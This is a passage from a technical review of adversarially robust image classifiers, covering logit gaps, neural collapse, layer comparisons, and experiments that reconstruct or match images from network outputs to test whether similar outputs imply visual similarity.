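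Since the permitted alterations of differently labelled images never overlap, a function can meet the demands of adversarial training while ignoring appearance altogether. Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for data separated like this, using each image's distance to every class. A small variation on their construction makes the point about neighbours. Let $d_i(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training image of class $i$, and set

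$$f_i(x) = 20 \cdot \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d_i(x)}{0.106}\right),$$

where 0.106 is half the smallest distance between classes. Every training image gets 20 for its own class and 0 for the others. An alteration of up to 0.031 can lower the 20 to about 14 but leaves the other logits at 0, so the adversarial loss on the training set is practically zero. This function gives a black Great Dane and a white poodle identical logits, and gives a brown dog and a brown cat on the same sofa completely different ones.

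Real networks are unlikely to learn this function, which would be useless on new images. But it shows that any visual order in robust networks must come from how they generalise beyond the training images.

Making the Lipschitz bound hold everywhere would not change much. Suppose a change of eight levels can move each logit by at most 1. A change of 54 levels can then move each logit by up to 6.75, and the difference between two logits by up to 13.5. Switching from a lead of five for cat to a lead of five for dog changes the difference by only ten, which the bound allows, and leads in robust networks rarely exceed five.

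A more promising version of the intuition concerns the cues a network uses. If a change of eight levels can erase or reverse a faint pixel pattern, that pattern is useless to a network during adversarial training. The same change cannot turn a brown dog green or alter its outline much, so colour and shape remain useful. It seems plausible to me that a network relying on a few coarse cues like these should give similar logits to new pictures that share them, including pictures from other classes.

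 It is still a hypothesis about what networks learn, and only measurements can test it.

### Logit gaps

Smoothness does help to explain the logit gaps. If an attack within a limit $\varepsilon$ can move each logit by at most $L\varepsilon$, it can shrink the gap $g$ by at most $2L\varepsilon$, so the prediction is safe when

$$g > 2L\varepsilon.$$

A large gap between two logits does not protect a network if its outputs are very sensitive to small changes in the input. The standard networks of Seguin and colleagues had large gaps, yet attacks within 8/255 reduced their accuracy to 0% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. To close a gap of ten, an attack has to move one of the two logits by at least five. The robust networks had small gaps and small top logits, averaging about 3.5 with a long tail of higher values, but they still classified 41.5% of CIFAR-10 test images and 19.3% of CIFAR-100 test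 images correctly under attack.

If sensitivity is similar across images, the inequality also predicts that images with larger gaps are harder to attack within a given robust network. Seguin and colleagues found this in their robust networks, where images with gaps near zero were mostly not robust and the share that survived attack rose with the gap. In the standard networks, no images survived, whatever their gap. They still call small gaps a necessary condition for robustness overall. That can hold at most for test images, because late in training their robust networks had large gaps on training images and remained robust.

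### A solvable model of the logits

To explain these patterns, Seguin and colleagues built a model simple enough to solve with algebra. It replaces the real logits with surrogates:

1. Take a training image, keep its largest logit $\beta$ and discard the others.
2. Fill in the missing logits with values that minimise the cross-entropy loss while staying below $\beta$. To make this solvable, expand the loss as a power series up to the third order, assuming that the missing logits are small compared with $\beta$.
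3. If the network classified the image correctly, the solution gives every wrong class the same logit. If not, the true class gets one value and the remaining classes share another. Solutions for misclassified images exist only when $\beta$ is above 3.5.
4. Simplify further by using one value of $\beta$ for all correctly classified images and another for all misclassified ones.
5. Attack with a single small step along the gradient. To estimate how the logits respond, replace the network with a linear map fitted from the images to the surrogate logits.

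With $e$ for the error rate on training images, the predicted change in the gap of a correctly classified image is

$$\Delta g = -(1-e)\,\Omega_1\, g^2 - e\,\Omega_2\, h^2 - \dots$$

Here $h$ is the amount by which the predicted class beats the true class in misclassified images, $\Omega_1$ and $\Omega_2$ are non-negative weights that depend on the images and the attack strength, and the omitted term is also negative. Under this model, attacks therefore shrink gaps by an amount that grows with the square of the gap. If we ignore the misclassified images and set $(1-e)\Omega_1$ to 0.1, a gap of 2 shrinks by 0.4, or a fifth, and a gap of 8 shrinks by 6.4, or four fifths.

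This fits the data when comparing networks, since standard networks have large gaps and fail under attack. Seguin and colleagues also apply it to individual images, predicting that those with large gaps are the most vulnerable to attack. In their robust networks, however, the images with the largest gaps were the most likely to withstand it. The formula is not well suited to comparing images, because step 4 gives all correctly classified images the same gap.

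The model also predicts that a network with almost no training errors and large gaps on unaltered data will not be robust. Seguin and colleagues state this for networks trained on unaltered images, but the derivation uses only the gaps, the error rate and the images. The prediction should therefore also apply to their late robust networks, which contradict it.

Step 2 has a more basic problem. With $\beta$ fixed, lowering the logit of a wrong class always lowers the exact cross-entropy loss, so the optimal value of that logit is minus infinity. The finite solutions can only come from truncating the power series. Seguin and colleagues point out that the threshold of 3.5 is close to the average top logit in robust networks. This is weak support for the model, because the threshold is a minimum for misclassified images only.

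The model's most important limitation for neighbours is that it gives all wrong classes the same logit. Two correctly classified cats with the same $\beta$ get identical logits, even if one is brown and the other white. Cross-class neighbours in the real networks depend on which class comes second, but the model has no second-place class.

### Neural collapse

Neural collapse, a better-studied theory, makes a definite prediction about neighbours. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020 as a pattern that appears when training continues well after the network has fitted its training data. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) list its components in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. The penultimate-layer representations of all training images in a class converge on their class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equal in length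 and separated by equal angles. The final layer's weights line up with these means, and the network eventually assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two centred class means approaches $-1/(C-1)$. For ten classes this is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. In the ideal case, after subtracting the mean logit, every image of the first class has logits proportional to

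$$\left(1, -\tfrac{1}{9}, -\tfrac{1}{9}, \dots, -\tfrac{1}{9}\right).$$

All images of a class are then at distance zero from each other, and all other classes are equally far away. The outputs contain only the label, so the nearest neighbours of a brown dog are all the other dogs, whatever their colour, in no particular order.

This holds only for complete collapse. Neighbour lists depend on the order of distances, not their size, so a very tight cluster of dogs could exclude other classes and still be sorted by colour. Collapse is often far from complete. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) cites measurements in which the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was around 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for a reduced version of ImageNet.

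Su and colleagues tested whether robust networks collapse. They trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG, an older convolutional design, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs. They compared standard training, adversarial training and TRADES, another way of training robust networks. TRADES minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x), y) + 6 \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x), f(\bar{x})\big),$$

where the first term is the usual loss on the unaltered image $x$, and the second penalises any difference between the predictions for $x$ and for its altered copy $\bar{x}$.

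| Training | Unaltered training images | Attacked training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Collapse | No collapse around their true class; they jump close to the mean of a wrong class | No collapse |
| Adversarial | Collapse, though less tightly than in standard networks | Collapse to the same class means, less tightly | Even further from collapse |
| TRADES | No collapse | No collapse | No collapse |

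Adversarially trained networks therefore arrange their training images by class in much the same way as standard networks. This is close to what the artificial function above does, and it confirms that the objective is compatible with an arrangement by class alone. Images with the same penultimate representation have the same logits, so the result also holds for the outputs. It also supports the guess that robust networks late in training group their training images mostly by class. The CIFAR-10 neighbour figure came from epoch 40, a tenth of the way through the training that Su and colleagues used.

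The second term of the TRADES loss is the most direct requirement that outputs change little. Su and colleagues found that both terms of the loss went to zero, yet the measures of collapse stayed roughly ten times higher than under adversarial training, indicating less collapse. The remaining variation within classes could follow visual similarity, but Su and colleagues did not check whether it does.

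Test images also do not collapse fully onto their class means, which leaves room for visual order, but part of their spread comes from classification mistakes. Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) report CIFAR-10 test accuracies of 94.9% for a standard network and 87.6% for a robust one in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*. Suppose every test image sat exactly on the mean of its predicted class, with mistakes spread evenly over the other nine classes. The representations would then contain nothing about appearance beyond the predicted class. Yet with images grouped by true class, within-class variance would be about 12% of between-class variance in the standard network and 35% in the robust one. Measuring collapse by predicted class, or only on correctly classified test images, would remove this effect.

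Recent theory has mostly dealt with collapse in standard training. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, prove for a three-layer network that within-class variation nearly vanishes wherever the training loss and its gradient are both small. Earlier proofs mostly treated the representations as free variables, independent of the images, so they could not address the effect of altering an image. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) bounds the difference between within-class variance on training images and on new ones, and the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of training images per class. The difference is still large in robust networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, so a bound of this kind does not rule out visual order in test images.

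*Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) notes that the equal-angle arrangement of $C$ classes needs at least $C - 1$ dimensions, and studies the shapes that appear when there are fewer. A ResNet-18 has 512 feature dimensions, which is enough for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 but too few for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

In contrast to the visual-similarity account, *CCAR* (2026) proposes a training penalty that replaces the equal-angle arrangement with a block structure in the features. It argues that the nearly empty regions between blocks absorb adversarial alterations. If this works as described, a network can gain robustness from a stricter arrangement by class, without grouping images that look alike.

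### Less information but better reconstructions

Terzi, Achille and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2021) that robust networks keep less information about each image than standard networks do, at least of the information that the classifier can use. Even so, images can be reconstructed much more faithfully from the penultimate representations of robust networks.

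Their measure is Fisher information, which describes how strongly the distribution of the representation responds to small changes in the image. For a small alteration of length $\varepsilon$, the largest change an attacker can cause is approximately

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2} \lambda_{\max},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the network's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction. Adversarial training pushes this number down. Random noise mostly tests the average sensitivity over all directions, which can be low even when one direction is very sensitive.

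A trained network is deterministic, so its representation lacks the distribution needed to measure information. Terzi and colleagues therefore add noise to the weights, in amounts that do not raise the training loss much, and count only the information about the image that remains. They call this effective information and derive that it falls as Fisher information falls.

A toy case shows how this can coexist with good reconstruction. Suppose a network multiplies an image's brightness by 0.001 and stores the result. Multiplying the exact stored value by 1,000 recovers the brightness, but adding noise of size 0.01 to that value makes the brightness unrecoverable. Reconstruction uses exact values, so it can recover details that barely affect the classifier. These details also barely affect which images are neighbours, because they add very little to the distance between two images. A faithful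 reconstruction is therefore weaker evidence about neighbours than it may seem.

Terzi and colleagues also reconstructed images from the noisy representations to show what the classifier uses. They found that green is strongly associated with the class "frog", which they attribute to the lack of variety in CIFAR-10. This fits the argument about coarse cues. If green counts as evidence for "frog", a green picture of something else gets a higher frog logit and moves closer to the frogs. Neighbours from different classes would then match in colour because the network uses colour to predict the class.

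Their plots of penultimate representations on CIFAR-10 show classes mixing more as the training limit grows. The plots are only suggestive, because they use t-SNE, which distorts distances as it flattens many dimensions into two, and because accuracy also tends to fall as the limit grows.

The transfer experiments give firmer evidence that robust features contain more than label information. Terzi and colleagues froze ResNet-50 networks trained on one dataset and fitted only a new final layer for another. In transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers, accuracy was 58.3% with robust features and 36.6% with standard ones. In transfer from ImageNet to a dataset of dog breeds, whose pictures come from ImageNet, accuracy was 66.3% with robust features and 88.4% with standard ones. The robust features seem to keep general visual information that CIFAR-10 labels do not require, but lose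 some of the fine distinctions between similar classes. A linear layer can use information that contributes little to overall distances, so these experiments also do not show which images are neighbours.

### Comparing layers

Cianfarani and colleagues compared whole arrangements of images, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). For two layers with activations $X$ and $Y$ on the same images, centred so that each column averages zero, the linear version is

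$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top \rangle}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert}.$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the similarity of every pair of images in one layer, and $YY^\top$ the same for the other. CKA is high when the same pairs of images are similar in both layers.

On CIFAR-10 and two small subsets of ImageNet, standard and robust networks of the same design had low CKA with each other, so they arrange the same images quite differently. In standard networks, the layers formed blocks, with high similarity inside each block and low similarity outside it. Robust networks lacked these blocks, and even their distant layers arranged images similarly. Raising the training limit strengthened this effect, but making the network much wider changed it little.

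Cianfarani and colleagues interpret the similarity between layers as a lack of specialisation, possibly because robust training strains the network's capacity. It could also be that early layers respond to simple visual properties such as colour and edges, and robust networks preserve that arrangement nearly to the end, which would explain look-alike neighbours well. Cianfarani and colleagues did not test what the shared arrangement is based on, and CKA cannot show this, since two layers can share an arrangement by colour, by class or by anything else.

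Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, used model stitching. They joined the first layers of one trained network to the remaining layers of another and trained only the connection between them, a linear map plus a constant. If the combined network classifies images well, the later layers can use the earlier layers' outputs.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks, stitching robust and standard networks together preserved ordinary accuracy at every layer. Robustness was much harder to preserve, especially in the middle of the network, but a standard network's last layers could replace those of a robust network with little loss of robustness. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that representations near the output are easy to match because they already form clusters by class in both kinds of network. The last layers were also interchangeable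 between a CIFAR-10 network and one trained on house numbers, which also has ten classes.

This is compatible with the low CKA between robust and standard networks because stitching and CKA test different things. Stitching uses a linear connection, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. If one network spreads images out mainly by colour and another mainly by class, stretching can turn one arrangement into the other, even though an image's nearest neighbours differ completely between the two. Stitching therefore shows that the information is available, while CKA is closer to measuring which images are near each other.

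Balogh and Jelasity also stitched robust networks to themselves. When they trained the inserted connection for ordinary accuracy, that accuracy rose at almost every layer and robustness often fell sharply. The frozen layers must therefore have contained useful information that the original network was not using, much as Terzi and colleagues argue.

In a further test, images could still be reconstructed from a network with robust early layers and standard last layers, perhaps even better than from the fully robust network. The visual detail thus comes from the robust early layers, and the standard last layers pass it on. Comparing the output neighbours of this mixed network with those of the fully robust and standard networks would show whether the last layers also preserve an arrangement by appearance or turn it into one by class.

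## Reconstructing images from a classifier's outputs

Reconstruction experiments produce a picture from a network's output, which is another way to test how closely outputs follow appearance. Neighbour lists, by contrast, can only compare existing pictures. Researchers reconstruct pictures either by decoding the output or by matching it.

In decoding, researchers train a second network on many pairs of outputs and photographs until it can guess the photograph well from the output alone. If the guesses get a dog's colour right, the outputs contain information about colour. In matching, which needs no second network, researchers pick a photograph, start from noise or an unrelated picture, and adjust the pixels until the classifier's output is nearly the same as for the photograph. If the result looks like the photograph, images with similar outputs may generally look alike. If it looks like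 static, images with similar outputs can look very different, at least when artificial images count.

### Decoding logits

In 2016, Dosovitskiy and Brox decoded logits into images with the right colours, textures and rough layout, but with distorted objects. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021), Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues applied a much stronger image generator to three ImageNet classifiers: a standard ResNet-152, a robust ResNet-152 and a standard Inception-V3.

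Their decoder is a version of BigGAN, a generative adversarial network. (The word "adversarial" has nothing to do with adversarial training here. It refers to a contest in which a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones.) BigGAN normally receives a class label and produces some picture of that class. Teterwak and colleagues gave it all 1,000 logits $z$ instead, along with 120 random numbers for whatever the logits leave open. The logits enter the generator at its normalisation layers, where they set the scale and offset of each channel $y$:

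$$y' = \frac{y - \mathbb{E}[y]}{\mathbb{S}[y]}\,\gamma(z) + \beta(z)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ and $\mathbb{S}$ are the mean and standard deviation over a batch of images, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are small learned networks. The discriminator scores an image $x$ together with the logits:

$$D(x, z) = (w_1 + W_2 z)^\top \Psi(x)$$

$\Psi(x)$ is a learned summary of the image. The $w_1$ term raises the score of images that look real, and the $W_2 z$ term raises the score of images that fit these logits. An image of a generic dog therefore scores lower than an image of a dog that fits the logits of the original photograph. The images are 64 by 64 pixels, and the reconstructions are of test photographs that neither the classifier nor the generator was trained on.

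Reconstructions from all three classifiers' logits had roughly the right colours, textures and backgrounds. They mainly lost left-right orientation, exact positions and the number of objects. Standard logits therefore contain much more information about a test photograph than its class, and robust and standard networks differ only in degree.

To measure that difference, Teterwak and colleagues showed four people 64 photographs, each with a reconstruction from the robust ResNet and one from the standard ResNet, and asked which was closer to the original. They chose the robust network's reconstruction in 76.5% of the 256 judgements. Its reconstructions were also closer to the originals by LPIPS, a perceptual metric that compares two images through the activations of a trained network. The average distance was 0.3138 for the robust network and 0.3755 for the standard one.

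Four people is a very small sample, and with only one robust and one standard ResNet, other differences in their training could also matter. LPIPS is also shaky supporting evidence. When both decoders worked from the robust network's logits, the older decoder of Dosovitskiy and Brox scored slightly better on LPIPS (0.3092), although people preferred the new one in 87.5% of cases. Teterwak and colleagues suspect that the older decoder scores well because its training minimises a very similar measure.

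### Mistakes and unfamiliar pictures

The robust network's lower accuracy could explain some of the neighbours from other classes in the CIFAR-10 neighbour figure. Reconstructions of misclassified photographs help with this problem. Teterwak and colleagues found that these reconstructions resemble the original photographs about as closely as those of correctly classified ones do. If logits contained only the predicted class, a cat that the network mistakes for a dog would be reconstructed as a typical dog. They infer that the network's class boundaries are in the wrong place but that it still represents the picture well. A misclassified cat could therefore still have neighbours that resemble it. However, the comparison is by eye, and it shows what the logits contain, not which images are close together in the outputs.

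The generator also worked on pictures unlike anything in ImageNet. Without retraining, it reconstructed small CIFAR-100 photographs, handwritten digits and items of clothing much better from robust logits than from standard ones. The digits are the most informative case because ImageNet has no class for a handwritten seven, so the generator cannot reconstruct one by drawing a typical member of the predicted class. It must be using the pattern of scores across many classes that don't describe the image.

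Some of what appears in a reconstruction comes from the generator. When Teterwak and colleagues rotated photographs by 90 degrees, textures survived but animals came out badly distorted, since animals in ImageNet are nearly always upright. The distortion may come from the classifier, the generator or both. A poor reconstruction therefore does not prove that the classifier's outputs lack the information, and the generator may have added convincing details that the outputs don't contain.

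More recent work confirms that the quality of a reconstruction depends heavily on the method. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reconstructs ImageNet images from the deepest features of a fixed ResNet-50. Its method reaches a structural similarity of 0.417 with the originals (identical images score 1), while an earlier technique reaches 0.076. These reconstructions use features rather than logits, but a poor reconstruction from a standard network's logits may also be due to the method rather than to missing information.

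A reconstruction can also look like the original image but have different logits. Teterwak and colleagues fed reconstructions of correctly classified photographs back into the classifier. The robust network gave the same class in 54% of cases and the standard one in 49.3%. So about half of the reconstructions change class, even though many look faithful to people. Decoding therefore cannot establish what images with similar logits look like.

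### Changing the logits before decoding

Teterwak and colleagues also edited the logits to see how the reconstructions changed. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the predictions, but shifting them all up or down by up to 0.3 changed the contrast and sharpness of the robust network's reconstructions. Sometimes it also changed shapes, as in a hockey scene where three players merged into one.

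Teterwak and colleagues checked this without the generator. They multiplied the pixel values of real photographs to make them brighter or darker, then found the constant that best turned the new logits back into the old ones. This constant rose steadily with brightness for the robust network, but rose and then fell for the standard network. Since the loss does not depend on such constants, they attributed this pattern to a bias of the training procedure.

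Multiplying all of the robust network's logits by a factor between about one half and two changed almost nothing in the reconstruction except contrast and sharpness. In the standard network, the same scaling slightly altered the content, such as the shape of a coral reef. The robust network therefore encodes the content of the picture in the direction of the logit vector, and mostly contrast and sharpness in its length.

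This finding affects how one should compare logits. If it also holds for CIFAR-10 networks, the neighbour lists of Seguin and colleagues, which use cosine similarity, depend mostly on content and little on contrast or sharpness. Brightness would affect them more, because it shifts all the logits together. Euclidean distance might place two photographs of the same scene far apart because one is blurry.

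A third edit, adding random noise, is more relevant to which images are neighbours because it moves the logits a known distance. Teterwak and colleagues added independent noise with a variance of 0.55 to each of the 1,000 logits, which moves the vector by about $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.55} \approx 23$. The robust network's reconstructions changed, but a viewer could still tell which ones came from the same photograph. The standard network's reconstructions changed much more.

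They took this as a sign that the standard network's logits are packed more tightly, so that a move of the same length changes the picture more. To check, they measured how far photographs from ten random classes lie from the average logits of their class. The mean distance was 43.78 in the robust network and 42.33 in the standard one.

This is weak support. The difference is about 3%, probably too small to explain the contrast between the reconstructions, and the comparison ignores the overall scale of the logits. Doubling every logit of a network doubles all its distances without changing which images are neighbours. It would be more useful to divide the spread within classes by the distance between classes. If the robust network has smaller logits overall, as in the CIFAR-10 networks of Seguin and colleagues, its classes are more spread out relative to its scale than the raw figures suggest.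 If its logits are larger, its classes may be tighter than the standard network's. The noise test has the same weakness, because equal noise disturbs small logits more than large ones.

Even once its scale is settled, random noise poorly approximates the difference between two photographs. It affects all logits independently, and a generator may be able to average much of it out, whereas photographs of a cat and a dog differ consistently in particular logits.

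Teterwak and colleagues also decoded points on a straight line between two photographs' logits. Both networks gave natural-looking pictures, and the robust network's sequence was smoother. This suggests that moderate distances in robust logits correspond to moderate changes in appearance, as they must if neighbouring images are to look alike. But the generator is trained to make a natural picture from any logits, and the researchers again judged smoothness by eye.

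### Matching a representation

The best-known matching experiment is that of Engstrom and colleagues. They took a starting image $x_1$ and a target image $x_2$ and searched for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_\delta \; \lVert R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2) \rVert_2,$$

where $R$ is the penultimate representation. The search takes 10,000 steps of gradient descent on the pixels. Earlier work usually added a term that favours smooth or natural-looking images. Engstrom and colleagues left it out, so that nothing except the network would shape the result.

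With a robust ResNet-50, the image found this way looked like the target whatever the starting image, while with a standard ResNet-50 it often still looked like the starting image, even though its representation was close to the target's. The networks were trained on a version of ImageNet with only nine broad classes. The "dog" class merges 118 ImageNet classes, so the networks could predict the labels without telling one breed from another. The robust network's images also resembled the target when the target was an artificial pattern or a photograph from a class outside the training set, and the results were nearly the same when the networks were trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

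The robust result has two possible explanations. All images with nearly the same robust representation may look alike. Alternatively, many kinds of image may share it, and gradient descent may find the look-alike ones because the gradients of robust networks tend to follow visible features. Teterwak and colleagues point out that a decoder does not depend on these gradients, so their results suggest that robust outputs contain more visual detail. The results do not show whether other, quite different images share the same output.

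Engstrom and colleagues then repeated the search with a limit on how far the image could move from its starting point:

$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le r} \; \frac{\lVert R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2) \rVert_2}{\lVert R(x_2) \rVert_2}$$

In the standard network, a small $r$ is enough to get close to the target's representation. In the robust network, the distance stays large until $r$ is far greater than 3, the limit on alterations during training. Even when $r$ is too small for a good match, features of the target start to appear in the image.

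They conclude that looking similar may be necessary for having similar robust representations. The limited search supports only a weaker claim, that a small change in pixels cannot produce a large change in the representation. A Lipschitz bound already covers that direction, but it is a real finding that the claim holds well beyond the training limit, since training does not directly require it. The search stays near the starting image, so it cannot rule out a very different picture elsewhere that matches the target.

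Engstrom and colleagues also generated images to match weighted averages of two images' representations. With the robust network, the resulting pictures change plausibly from one image into the other, whereas averaging the pixels superimposes two faint pictures. Like the decoded sequences, this is evidence about intermediate distances as well as exact matches.

Class labels do not seem to be necessary for any of this. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* starts from CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The authors fine-tuned its image encoder $\phi$ to minimise

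$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert \phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x + \delta) \rVert_2^2,$$

which keeps the vector of an altered image close to the one the original encoder gave the unaltered image. No label or caption enters this loss. Starting from a noisy grey image and maximising cosine similarity to a photograph's vector, they recovered its subjects, colours and layout, and sometimes small details such as text, from a vector of only 640 numbers. The same search on the original encoder produced noise. Different random starts led to pictures that differed mainly in small shifts of position or mirror flips.

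Matching also works better for some images than for others within the same network. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the objective of Engstrom and colleagues to inspect networks trained on the outputs of a robust teacher. For images that the paper classes as learnable for the student, the matches keep clear object shapes, in sharp contrast to the matches for other images. A few attractive examples may therefore not represent a whole dataset.

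### Whether matched images look the same to people

In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) surveyed people instead of judging the reconstructions by eye themselves. Starting from random noise, they generated images that match a target photograph in the penultimate layer. Participants chose whether each result looked more like the target or the starting noise. The table gives the share of choices for the target. For the robust networks, it also gives two automatic scores, which use LPIPS instead of people to make the choice.

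| Dataset and network | People, robust | People, standard | LPIPS, plain search | LPIPS, search for unlike images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 0.2% | 63.3% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 98.7% | 9.8% | 82.8% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Inception-V3 | 82.0% | 0.2% | 23.3% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 38.8% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 5.3% | 51.0% | 14.0% |
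| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 95.5% | 0.0% | 55.5% | 11.0% |

In most rows, the gap between robust and standard networks is very large. But the choice is easy, since a reconstruction needs only a faint likeness to the target to resemble it more than static. Nanda and colleagues therefore ran a harder test on ImageNet, in which people matched each reconstruction to one of three photographs that earlier participants had judged similar to each other. Participants got 97.1% right for the robust ResNet-50 and 87.8% for a robust ResNet-18, where guessing would give 33%. This is good evidence that the reconstructions share specific visible features with their targets, not only a general impression.

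The CIFAR-10 VGG-16 is an exception. It is nearly as accurate as the ResNet-18 on unaltered images (79.8% against 80.8%) and nearly as robust (48.4% against 50.9%), yet people chose the target for only 38.8% of its matches. Robustness alone is evidently not enough to make images with the same representation look alike. Architecture matters too, although the ImageNet VGG-16 did well.

The last column of the table tests whether similar representations require similar looks. Here Nanda and colleagues searched for images that match the target's representation but look as different from it as possible. They minimised

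$$\frac{\lVert R(x_t) - R(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert R(x_t) \rVert_2} - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the target and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The scores of nearly all the robust networks collapsed, to between 0.3% and 3.0% on CIFAR-10 and at most 14% on ImageNet.

This is less surprising given that a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and a ResNet-18 representation has only 512. At a typical image, there are therefore at least 2,560 independent directions in which a tiny change leaves the representation unchanged. Adversarial training does not remove these directions and can only affect which images they lead to and how easily a search finds them.

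The percentages in the last column probably exaggerate the failure, because the search increases LPIPS and the results are then measured with LPIPS. Small alterations to an image can easily distort its LPIPS score, so some of these images may look more like the target than their scores suggest. The human surveys covered only the plain search. Still, Nanda and colleagues print examples from a robust ResNet-50 that look nothing like their targets, and a few real examples are enough to refute the claim that images with similar outputs must look alike. It remains true that a plain search on most robust networks ends at images that look like the target, although a search designed to avoid such images can succeed.

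Nanda and colleagues also found that stronger hand-designed changes to the training images, such as turning them grey or blurring them, did not help standard networks. At least early and midway through training, the best scores came from a network trained adversarially, without labels, to give altered versions of the same picture similar representations. Together with the CLIP results, this makes it unlikely that look-alike matches depend on learning class labels.

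### Model metamers

In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a photograph at a chosen stage of a network. They matched images at many stages, from early layers to the final class scores, which makes this the matching experiment closest to the outputs.

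An image that matches a photograph at one stage of the classifier also matches it at every later stage, but may not match it at earlier ones. An image matched only at the logits can therefore look the most different from the photograph.

For each of 400 photographs, Feather and colleagues started from noise and adjusted the image over 24,000 steps to bring the network's activations closer to those the photograph produced. They kept the resulting image, called a metamer, only if it matched its photograph better than random pairs of images match each other on three measures, and if the network still put both in the same category, out of 16 broad ones. Participants then saw the metamer for 0.3 seconds and picked one of the 16 categories.

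For standard networks, people recognised metamers from early stages well, but did little better than chance at the last stages, where many metamers look like noise. Adversarial training made late-stage metamers much easier to recognise in every variant tested. Training on random alterations of the same size did not, so the benefit comes from the search for worst-case alterations and not from noisy images in general. Adding a preference for smooth images to the search that generates metamers made a standard network's metamers somewhat easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did. People still recognised late-stage metamers from adversarially trained networks less well than natural photographs.

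More robust models did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision models, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but most of that came from the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, that were equally robust without adversarial training. The version that reduced the distortions that arise when a network shrinks its internal maps had much more recognisable metamers than the version that began with filters modelled on the visual cortex. These results, like those for the CIFAR-10 VGG-16, suggest that something in the training or design affects how recognisable metamers are, beyond its effect on robustness.

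The test is a limited measure of visual similarity because participants named a category and did not compare pictures. A metamer of a black Great Dane would pass even if it looked like a white poodle. An unrecognisable metamer proves that images with the same outputs can look completely different, but a recognisable one may still differ from its photograph in colour or pose. The matching task of Nanda and colleagues is better evidence about visual similarity.

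Other networks tend to misclassify the metamers of a standard network, but they do better with those of a robust one. Feather and colleagues infer that each standard network is insensitive to some differences between images that other networks and people detect, and that adversarial training removes some of these quirks. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried to cancel out such quirks by matching one image to several networks in turn, at about 80% of their depth. The images made with a group of robust convolutional networks looked natural and were recognisable. Those made with a group of robust vision transformers also looked natural but scored low on recognisability, which Lukas and colleagues measured with classifiers instead of people.

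### Images on which robust networks disagree

A looser form of matching fixes only the favoured class. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers and searched the inputs of a BigGAN generator for pictures that one classifier assigns to class $A$ and the other to class $B$. The search minimises

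$$-\log f(A \mid x) - \log g(B \mid x),$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the two classifiers' probabilities. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 such pictures, with ten answers per picture.

Each of the four classifiers matched people's answers in 48.6% to 51.3% of cases on the pictures made to target it, while the majority of the other participants predicted a person's answer in 85.0% to 86.8%. The first range is not as bad as it sounds, because every answer matches exactly one of the two classifiers, so the average over the four has to be 50% whatever people choose. Reznik and colleagues rightly say that a single classifier could have done much better at the expense of the others, but none did.

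Their results for 17 other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, are easier to interpret. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, whereas participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were designed to be unusually hard for robust models, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary photographs. The results also reveal little about which images have similar logits, because they concern where class boundaries lie. A picture can get a high probability for "lion" and still have logits far from those of any real lion. The results do show that a robust network can be confident in a class even when the image doesn't look like that class to people.

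### From reconstructions to neighbours

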